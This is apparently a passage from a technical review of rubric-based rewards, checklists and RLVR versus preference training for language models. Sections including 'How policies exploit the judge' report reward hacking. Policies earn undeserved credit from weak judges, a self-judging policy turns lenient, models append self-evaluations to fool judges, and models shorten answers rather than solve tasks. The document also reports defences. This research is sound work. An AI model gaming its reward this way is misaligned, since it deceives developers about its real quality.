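A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. They collected about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both from reference answers. One medical rubric includes criteria for calculating a bicarbonate dose correctly, recommending that only part of the dose be given at first, and explaining why.

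The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their main baseline, the same judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics brought relative gains over that baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians wrote criteria for, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In the best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single score, with no weighted formula.

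GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so part of the 31% may reflect that judge's biases. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so it largely avoids this problem. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

A further experiment on HealthBench compared different ways of writing the rubrics:

| Training signal | Score on 1,000 held-out prompts |
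|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and using both helped more. The model's rubrics matched the physicians' only when it had reference answers to work from, so human expertise still helped, but through those answers rather than through ratings.

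Automatically generated rubrics can also copy mistakes. One published science rubric gives four points for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" in the original question, and o3-mini copied it into a criterion.

### Checklists, and a policy that marks itself

A checklist is a rubric whose yes-or-no items usually count equally. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, cites evidence from Viswanathan and colleagues, among others, that splitting instructions into checklist items works consistently better than using a reward model's single score.

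One reason may be that judges are better at narrow questions. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft-SVeRL* on instructions whose constraints a program can also check, so they knew the right verdicts. When they asked a 20-billion-parameter judge whether a whole response was correct, it accepted 47.7% of correct responses and rejected 66.2% of wrong ones. When they asked about one constraint at a time, it accepted 87.3% of satisfied constraints and rejected 71.7% of violated ones. Youden's index, which determines how fast GRPO learns from a faulty checker, rose from 0.14 to 0.59.

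Averaging the items also cancels some of the judge's random mistakes, at the cost of giving partial credit to incomplete responses.

Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere on about 56,000 instructions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and an outside model judged the responses. The policy's IFEval score rose from 73.89 to 85.00 with a 120-billion-parameter judge, compared with 88.92 when a program checked the constraints. Shorter runs separated the effect of the checklist from that of the judge:

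| Who wrote the checklist | IFEval with the 20B judge | IFEval with the 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The starting policy | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| Nobody (the true constraints served as items) | 85.90 | 86.58 |

With the smaller judge, improving the checklist raised the score more than improving the judge did. When the starting policy acted as the judge, the score didn't improve, even with DeepSeek-R1's checklists.

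Soft-SVeRL goes further and lets the policy keep judging its own responses as it learns. This avoids running a second model, but the policy can now raise its reward either by writing better responses or by judging them more leniently. In a plain version of the method, the judge began to answer yes to almost everything, and the IFEval score fell to 55.1 after 400 steps.

To prevent this, the researchers also trained the policy as a judge, using examples with known labels and its own recent responses. They added a penalty for yes votes on responses that had failed part of the checklist. With eight votes per item, the score reached 77.02 after 100 steps, a gain of about three points. This gain depended on labelled verdicts from outside the policy. A program could supply those labels for IFEval's constraints, but for most open-ended tasks a person or a stronger model would have to.

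### How policies exploit the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

$r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias, such as scoring long or flattering answers too high, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases $B$ instead of quality. The noise does less harm, as with random checker errors.

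In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's progress came from judge errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific prompts with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The rubrics were the same for both. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

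| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most new credit was undeserved. This estimate is conservative, because credit counted as undeserved only if the whole panel rejected it. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

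The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In about 36%, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole, for instance by passing a response that said when to see a doctor although the rubric also asked why. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

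### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Even a perfect judge would not fix gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those of the starting model. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they were not. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model's on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

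A likely explanation is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including a fact, warning or formatting feature, and only 8.6% to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. A policy can satisfy the first kind by writing more, and the trained policy's responses did become longer and contain more false claims. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer needs, but they can't foresee every way an answer might mislead.

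The evidence is limited because the panel consists of language models, the researchers ran each configuration once, and the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline in quality is a correlation. But language-model judges are known to favor long answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter responses is harder to dismiss as bias.

A criterion against long answers may not be enough, because the judge has to notice when an answer is too long. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic conversations with known labels. It identified 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. Models also have trouble predicting faults when they write rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the criteria about pitfalls, the trained policy's score stayed at 37.2%.

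### Human ratings inside the judge

Many judge models have learned from human preferences. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) lists GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3 as models trained with RLHF or related methods, and many judges come from these families. If a judge learned from human ratings to favor confident answers, it may pass that preference on to the policy even when no one rates the policy's responses. Training with such a judge requires no new human labels, but it still depends on the human ratings used to train the judge.

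If a judge model was trained on human ratings, the taste it learned from them can influence its choice between two poems much more than its judgment of whether a response mentions running water. Constitutional AI offers some evidence that a judge can do without such training. In one version, the judge was a pretrained model that had never learned from human ratings, and the resulting assistant was still rated less harmful than assistants trained with human feedback. The system still used human ratings in the form of helpfulness comparisons.

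### Preference data in another form

Some methods derive their checks from preference data, so it is unclear whether they replace human ratings or repackage them. Wang and Xiong's AutoRule uses DeepSeek-R1 to explain why the preferred response is better in each of 256 preference pairs. DeepSeek-R1 then turns these explanations into rules and merges the duplicates, which typically leaves 1–2% as many rules. During training, a small Llama model judges whether each response follows each rule, and AutoRule adds the share of rules followed to an ordinary reward model's score.

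The trained Llama 3 8B model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. The best baseline, which used the same reward model without the rules, won 16.8%. The judge's instructions also required responses to be concise, so the extracted rules may not explain the whole gain. The judge was also not fully consistent, giving the more common answer about 84% of the time when the researchers repeated its verdicts 100 times.

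The preference pairs used for this result came from UltraFeedback, where a language model chose the better responses. Rules extracted from a second dataset, in which humans gave the preferences, matched its preferences more closely than the UltraFeedback rules matched theirs.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) turned about 20,000 preference pairs into multiple-choice questions in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. The policy is given a prompt and two responses in random order, reasons about them, and answers A or B. A program gives it 1 for picking the preferred response and 0 otherwise, so a random guess earns 1 half the time. This counts as RLVR because the program compares the answer exactly with an answer key, but the key consists entirely of preference labels.

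Learning to choose between responses made the policy better at writing them. Across seven benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 3.29 points higher on average than one trained with a reward model on the same amount of data. But training on these questions alone made the model's responses very short. To prevent that, the researchers mixed in a small number of ordinary prompts scored by a reward model, so this method also relies on a reward model.

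### Better judges, and rubrics that change

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, since it cut undeserved credit by more than half in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, but it costs more to run on every response. It is cheaper to use a strong judge only for occasional checks during training, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the policy every 20 steps. On medical prompts, the scores Claude gave peaked at step 240 and then fell, while those from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

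Their remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the policy can't count on any one of them. All responses to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, which keeps GRPO's comparison fair. If three criteria make the same demand, dropping each independently half the time removes the demand only one time in eight. A variant therefore groups similar criteria and drops them together. Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model under the basic method were:

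| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late in training | Science, peak | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have produced a better science model than any of the three runs ended with.

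Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate the stopping point without a second judge. They sample responses from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how likely the same policy is to write those responses without it. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score did not indicate when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end.

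None of this fixes a bad rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed criterion before training begins. Suppose the prompt asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is "check the options in at least two separate steps". A model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it to break the criterion. It also writes the best response it can while ignoring the criterion, then edits that one to comply. The criterion is kept only if the complying version is better in both pairs. This one fails because a one-step answer can be just as good.

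Judging rubrics by the responses they lead to is more reliable than reading them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tested this by adding a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics. A model comparing the rubric texts identified the better rubric 40% of the time, while one comparing the resulting responses did so 91% of the time. The method needs no human annotators, but another language model judges which response is better. The paper also repairs rubrics before training, and presents this as a complement to methods such as dropout that act during training.

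A rubric written in advance can still miss behaviour that appears only as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a case where models learned to fool the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work, and the researchers added criteria against this. Other projects they cite automate this step by comparing pairs of responses during training and writing new criteria from the differences. Changing the criteria can make them harder to exploit, but a reward of 0.7 late in training may not represent the same quality as 0.7 at the start, so developers need a fixed outside test to tell whether the model has improved.

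## How do labelling needs and results compare with preference training?

Preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) both require human work. People's judgements of responses go out of date as the model changes, but a task that a program can mark stays useful as long as the model sometimes passes it and sometimes fails.

### Counting the human work

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Four responses form six pairs and nine form 36, so the rankings contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The following year, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. Public datasets are much smaller. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has a little over 40,000 comparisons, and Lambert names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent human preference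 data released for training models.

Here are those figures beside three training sets for RLVR:

| Training data | What people judged or prepared | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings of four to nine responses | About 33,000 prompts |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Choices between two responses | About 1.4 million choices |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Choices between two responses | More than 40,000 choices |
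| Tülu 3, RLVR stage (2024) | Mathematics answers and constraint functions | About 30,000 prompts |
| DAPO (2025) | Mathematics problems with whole-number answers | About 17,000 prompts |
| IFBench's training set (2025) | 54 constraint functions | 95,373 prompts |

The work in the last row required the least effort per prompt. A program made the prompts by attaching constraints to existing requests, and Pyatkin and colleagues had to write only 29 of the 54 functions themselves.

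Developers rarely publish what they pay for comparisons. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000 and says the vendor typically delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks. The early batches help both sides agree on what they want, and the developer often throws much of that data away. Developers must book annotators for mathematics and programming weeks ahead because demand for them is so high. Large contracts can cost millions of dollars, and Lambert thinks developers have likely spent millions on comparisons that never contributed to a final model.

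Answer keys also cost money, but often someone else has already paid for them. The mathematics problems in Tülu 3 came from two existing collections, where people had already solved them. Labelling costs for RLVR look small partly because they exclude this earlier work. A developer in a field without ready-made collections may have to hire experts to write and solve problems. Lambert says that writing prompts and working on very difficult tasks are now the main uses of human data outside preference collection.

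### Why a check goes further than a comparison

A human preference label covers only the two responses that were compared, whereas a check function takes any response as input, so it works just as well on responses the model writes later.

At 16 responses per prompt, one pass through the 95,373 constraint prompts would produce about 1.5 million responses, more than the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. The same 54 functions would score them all. A second pass would double the number of scores without any more human work.

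A reward model narrows this gap, because it can also score any response. But as Liu and colleagues point out, it can become unreliable as training moves the policy away from the responses people compared, so developers collect new comparisons during training. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection for Llama 2.

A comparison can also contain information that a check lacks. Many annotators record how strongly they prefer one response, although training usually keeps only which one they chose. PRISM, a 2024 dataset that Liu and colleagues describe, records the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries along with details about their backgrounds. Researchers can use it to study how preferences vary between groups, which they couldn't do with an answer key.

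### Training on one problem

If a check can score any number of responses, a developer may not need many prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (April 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem and compared it with a copy trained on 1,209 problems.

One of the problems concerns wind on a sail. The pressure $P$ is proportional to the sail's area $A$ and the cube of the wind speed $V$, so $P = kAV^3$. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet of sail, and the model has to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The first set of figures gives $k = 1/256$, and the second then gives $V^3 = 2048$, so $V$ is about 12.7. The stored answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

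The researchers copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight responses to each copy, so every training step used 1,024 attempts at the same question. These were the results, with the average taken over six mathematics tests:

| Training data | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| One geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both problems | 74.8 | 36.6 |
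| 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The sail problem was typical. The researchers tried 14 problems one at a time, and 12 raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The model hardly ever earned a reward on the other two, because one had a wrong stored answer and the other was too difficult, but they still raised the score by 18 and 9 points. These two gains probably came from a term in the training objective that encourages varied output. Used alone, with no reward for correct answers, that term raised the score by 27 points.

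The model solved its only training problem, the sail problem, nearly every time before step 100, but further training raised its average test score by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Its responses to the sail problem eventually turned into multilingual gibberish with correct working mixed in, while its responses to test questions stayed readable and accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward keeps the answer correct while the term that encourages varied output leads the model to try different ways of reaching it.

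### What the model already knew

A question about a sail can't teach a model geometry or number theory, yet the model's scores rose in both. The model must already have had most of the necessary knowledge, and several of the researchers' other results support this.

The untrained model could nearly solve the problem. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 about 58% of the time. It usually got every step right except the final cube root, where its answers varied.

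Much of the model's low starting score came from how it presented answers. Only about 60% of its responses to MATH-500 put the final answer in a box, where the scoring program expected it, and about 40% ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore tried rewarding any response in which the program could find an answer, right or wrong. Training on all 1,209 problems with this reward raised the average score from 17.6 to 28.7, compared with 35.9 when answers had to be correct. About three fifths of the gain from ordinary training could therefore be achieved without checking whether answers were correct.

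A larger Qwen model's MATH-500 score rose from 51.0 to 75.4 without any training when the researchers put the sail problem and the model's own solution into the prompt as an example. Training on the problem brought the score to 79.2. The example seems to have shown the model how to lay out its work.

The results also depend on the model. Qwen's mathematics models improved even with random rewards, so they may be unusually easy to improve. The average score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 17.5 to 19.0 after training on one problem and to 19.8 after training on all 1,209. A small Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained 6.9 points from one problem and 10.5 from sixteen, so more problems did help this model, for which formatting was presumably less of an obstacle.

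The method still needs data. The model learned its mathematics from a large amount of text before reinforcement learning began. Finding the sail problem also required answers to all 1,209 problems, because the researchers first trained on the full set for 500 steps and looked for the problems on which the model's accuracy varied most. The method didn't save computing time. The run on the sail problem reached its best MATH-500 score at step 1,860, after about 1.9 million attempts.

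It also matters whether the stored answers are right. When Wang and colleagues gave random wrong answers to 90% of the 1,209 problems, the average fell to 31.2, below the 35.0 from the sail problem alone. They also changed the stored answer to the sail problem itself:

| Stored answer | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (original) | 74.8 |
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4 |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0 |
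| A large number that the model never gives | 64.4 |

These are each run's best scores on this test, so the first is a little higher than in the earlier table. The answer 4 did more harm than the impossible answer because the model could learn to produce it. The impossible answer never earned a reward, so the model got only the benefit of more varied output.

### Training on two prompts

In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) chose prompts by how often the model solves them. They paired a hard problem, which the model solves about once in eight attempts, with an easy one, which it fails about once in eight. GRPO gives a lone success or failure a lot of weight, so each update can contain one strong example to follow and one to avoid.

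They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such a pair and compared it with a model trained on the same 1,209 problems that Wang and colleagues had used. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved on a single attempt, and the percentage solved at least once in 64:

| Test | Attempts | Untrained | Two prompts | 1,209 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 64 | 37.6 | 41.6 | 43.6 |
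| AMC 2023 | 1 | 34.5 | 48.0 | 61.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 64 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 45.8 | 65.6 | 76.2 |
| MATH-500 | 64 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 93.1 |

The hard training problem came from AIME 2025, so the researchers removed it from the test.

With one attempt per problem, the model trained on two prompts did much worse than the model trained on the larger set. With 64 attempts, it did better on two tests, but the untrained model scored within about two points of it on those tests. The larger training set mainly made the model more likely to get a problem right the first time, which matters to a user who sees only one answer.

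This shortfall is bigger than the one Wang and colleagues found. One reason may be that Pang and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps and didn't pick the best version from the run. Wang and colleagues reported the version with the best test scores, which in some cases came after more than 1,000 steps.

Pang and colleagues also credit their results to a modified form of GRPO, in which a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$ instead of 0. On the same two prompts, it solved 22.2% of AIME 2025 problems within eight attempts, compared with 16.3% for ordinary GRPO. But in their own formula, dividing by the standard deviation almost entirely cancels $\lambda$, so the two methods should compute nearly the same advantages. The cause of the difference is unclear and could be chance variation between runs.

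### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Needing fewer labels is of little use if the resulting models are worse. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this for instructions with constraints by training two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with preference pairs and the other with a check on its responses.

To build the pairs, they gave each prompt to five models, including Tülu 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, and ran the check functions on the responses. The preferred response had to satisfy every constraint, and the rejected response had to break at least one. The best model satisfied all the constraints only 26% of the time, and the worst 6%. More than half of the fully correct responses were to prompts with a single constraint, and only 2% were to prompts with five. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts, which made it harder to find both a correct and an incorrect response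 to the same prompt.

This left 31,751 prompts with a usable pair. The researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on the pairs with DPO and another on the same prompts with GRPO. They did this twice, once from the version that had only gone through supervised training and once from the version that had also gone through DPO:

| Starting model | Test | After DPO | After GRPO |
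|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | IFEval | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| Supervised training only | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Supervised training and DPO | IFEval | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| Supervised training and DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, by 9 to 10 points on IFEval and by 1 to 3 on IFBench, whose constraints were new to both copies. The paper gives a starting IFEval score of 81.1 for the model already trained with DPO, so more DPO doesn't seem to have improved that score.

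The check functions chose the winners and no human rated any of these responses, so the experiment compares two ways of using the same automatic checks, not automatic checks with human judgement. The two ways differ in more than the update formula. The DPO copy learned from two fixed responses per prompt, written by other models, while the GRPO copy learned from many responses of its own, which changed as it improved.

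### Fresh responses or a different algorithm?

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* separates these two differences. The researchers, mostly at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on its own responses and varied how often they updated the copy generating those responses to match the model being trained. They never updated it in the offline runs, and in the online runs they updated it after every training step, as GRPO does.

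They trained one set of models on mathematics problems, with a program to check the answers, and another on everyday requests, with a reward model to score the responses. For mathematics, the pair was a random correct response and a random wrong one. For everyday requests, it was the highest-scoring response and the lowest. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge the answers:

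| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, responses from a model replaced every 10 steps | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points on MATH-500 and nearly 22 on AlpacaEval. Moving from online DPO to GRPO lowered both scores slightly but raised the Arena-Hard score.

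Offline training may do worse because its pairs show only the starting model's mistakes. Once training has corrected those, the pairs contain no examples of the mistakes the model makes now.

The responses didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. On mathematics, replacing the response-writing model every 100 steps gave 58.9, as good as any other setting. This makes training more efficient because many machines can write the responses for the next 100 steps at once. On everyday requests, an interval of 100 steps was too unstable to use. The researchers also gave DPO more of the information that GRPO uses by pairing every correct response to a prompt with every wrong one, but this made no real difference.

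These findings suggest that much of GRPO's advantage in the experiment with constraints came from sampling new responses rather than from its formula. They don't prove it, because the tasks and models were different and the offline pairs in that experiment came from other models.

Human annotators can't judge every new response quickly enough for online training. A developer who relies on them must therefore either train offline and get a weaker result, or train a reward model to judge responses in their place and accept its mistakes.

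### Offline training at a fifth of the cost

Generating fresh responses takes a lot of compute, and in some cases an offline method may be good enough. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, measured this trade-off for a specialised task. They trained models to read two to five programs and pick the only correct one without running any of them. Running the programs beforehand had shown which one passed all its tests, so the reward was 1 for picking it and 0 otherwise.

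The table compares offline DPO with GRPO at the smallest and largest of three model sizes. The score is the average percentage of correct choices over four test sets. Random guessing would score 32.1.

| Model size | DPO score | GRPO score | DPO cost per step | GRPO cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 21.1 | 44.4 | $5.95 | $7.81 |
| 14 billion parameters | 73.9 | 80.5 | $7.09 | $36.99 |

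For the large model, DPO came within seven points at about a fifth of the cost, even including the cost of creating its dataset. For the small model, DPO saved little money and did worse than guessing, largely because only 43% of the model's responses contained an answer the program could read.

The difference also depended on the test set. In one, where the wrong programs still passed at least 70% of their tests, the large model scored 67.6 after DPO and 66.8 after GRPO, so online training with GRPO brought no benefit. It helped more when the programs came from models stronger than those used for the training data, or when the researchers had altered the programs to mislead the judge.

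Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried a compromise between online and offline training, a version of GRPO that makes several updates from each batch of responses. It worked less well than it had in Meta's experiments. For the large model it scored 75.3, barely better than DPO, and cost $31.14 per step, more than four times as much. They suggest that the results differ because their models reason at length before answering and Meta's didn't, and because they used an improved form of GRPO. They had no budget to repeat their runs with different random seeds, so small differences may not be reliable.

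A method that samples new responses but learns only from the correct ones scored about 12.6 points below GRPO at every size. DPO and GRPO both learn from bad responses as well as good ones, which may partly explain why DPO can come close to GRPO without new responses.

### Why open recipes use both

Developers don't have to choose between preference training and RLVR, and the makers of open models usually do both in sequence. Tülu 3 went through supervised training, then DPO, then RLVR. Pyatkin and colleagues list its scores after each stage, including GSM8K for school arithmetic and MMLU for general knowledge:

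| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |

DPO brought larger gains than RLVR on every test, including arithmetic, where one might expect RLVR to do best. RLVR then added about three points each on GSM8K and IFBench and very little elsewhere. DPO came first and had more room for improvement, which makes it look better than it would otherwise. In DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, rule-based rewards contributed most of the mathematical ability, and preference rewards mainly improved answers to everyday requests.

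An earlier preference stage can also make the later stage more effective, as it did for GRPO in the experiment with 31,751 prompts.

Meta's researchers tested whether the order matters. They trained the same Llama model with online DPO on mathematics problems and everyday requests, separately, one after the other, and mixed together:

| Training | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
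| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Everyday requests only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then everyday requests | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Everyday requests, then mathematics | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training only on everyday requests lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points. Training on these requests last was just as damaging and erased all the gains from the mathematics problems. When mathematics came last, the model kept most of the gains from both kinds of training. It also scored higher on Arena-Hard than after training on everyday requests alone, possibly because that test includes some mathematics and programming. Mixing the two gave the best mathematics score of the combined runs, but a lower score on Arena-Hard. The researchers used only one starting model, so the best order for others may differ.

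Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, follows the same order as Tülu 3. Its reasoning models first learn from worked solutions. DPO then trains them to prefer a larger model's responses to those of a much smaller one. The final stage is reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, instructions with constraints, and general chat, where a judge model scores the responses.

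Neither Tülu 3 nor Olmo 3 depends on people comparing its responses at the preference stage. For Tülu 3, a language model judges the responses in each pair, while Olmo 3 pairs responses from two models that differ in quality. Lambert says many new teams do something similar because human comparisons are so expensive to collect. In these recipes, the preference stage adds a signal about qualities that no program can check. Liu and colleagues give helpfulness, safety, tone and style as examples, and therefore regard RLVR as an addition to preference training rather than a replacement.

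## What limits growth to more prompts, tasks and compute?

Reinforcement learning used to be a brief stage at the end of training, but for some models it now uses more GPU time than pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares the two for three models:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
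| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | More than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimate) |

Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection AI. Its figures are the number of GPUs multiplied by the weeks they ran. Thinking Machines, which developed Inkling, published how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert estimated that number. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because it spends much of its time generating responses, which keeps the processors less busy.

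Lambert also shows figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on how Anthropic and OpenAI use their compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of the two companies' combined compute, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for later quarters are estimates.

Reflection's training run for Beam produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million. Reflection also penalised Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained this way "naively" learns not to solve the task, because writing less is easier than doing the work. He said the model needed a very large amount of reinforcement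 learning to learn to be both brief and correct.

### Prompts wear out

Extra compute is wasted on a prompt that the model always gets right, because a group of answers with equal scores gives GRPO no training signal. This happens with more prompts as the model improves.

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours with ProRL, a method for unusually long training runs. The model still gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only about a quarter of its 136,000 training tasks. Stronger models stop learning from their tasks sooner. With ProRL, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 kept improving for over 2,000 steps, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped after about 300.

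The problem is worse for larger models. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from widely used training sets and sampled eight responses to each from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model solved about four fifths of the problems on every attempt, failed 6.3% on every attempt, and had mixed results on the other 12.2%. So only about four prompts in a batch of 32 would contribute to the update.

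Discarding the uninformative problems therefore helps. Training on the whole collection raised the model's average score on eight mathematics tests by 1.1 points, while training on a filtered part raised it by 5.8. But filtering also discards the problems the model can't yet solve.

Some of those problems look impossible only because the model reaches the limit on response length before it can solve them. On a harder part of the collection, raising that limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%.

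### Making questions from text

One remedy is to create tasks from text that has no checkable answer. The internet has plenty of proofs, textbook explanations and programs without tests, and developers of RLVR datasets usually leave them out. Golden Goose, published in January 2026, turns them into multiple-choice questions:

1. GPT-5 reads a text and picks out several consecutive steps that matter to the reasoning.
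2. It replaces them with a blank and keeps the removed steps as the reference answer.
3. It writes wrong alternatives that resemble the removed steps in style and length.
4. The policy sees the text and the options in random order, and chooses one.
5. A program checks whether it chose the removed steps.

One text explains why a dark blue solution forms when someone adds ammonia to copper sulfate. The removed step is the reaction of ammonia with water:

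$$\mathrm{NH_3 + H_2O \rightleftharpoons NH_4^+ + OH^-}$$

In one wrong option, ammonia loses an electron, and in another, the reaction produces $\mathrm{O^{2-}}$ instead of $\mathrm{OH^-}$. The next line of the explanation uses $\mathrm{OH^-}$, so the policy can identify the missing step.

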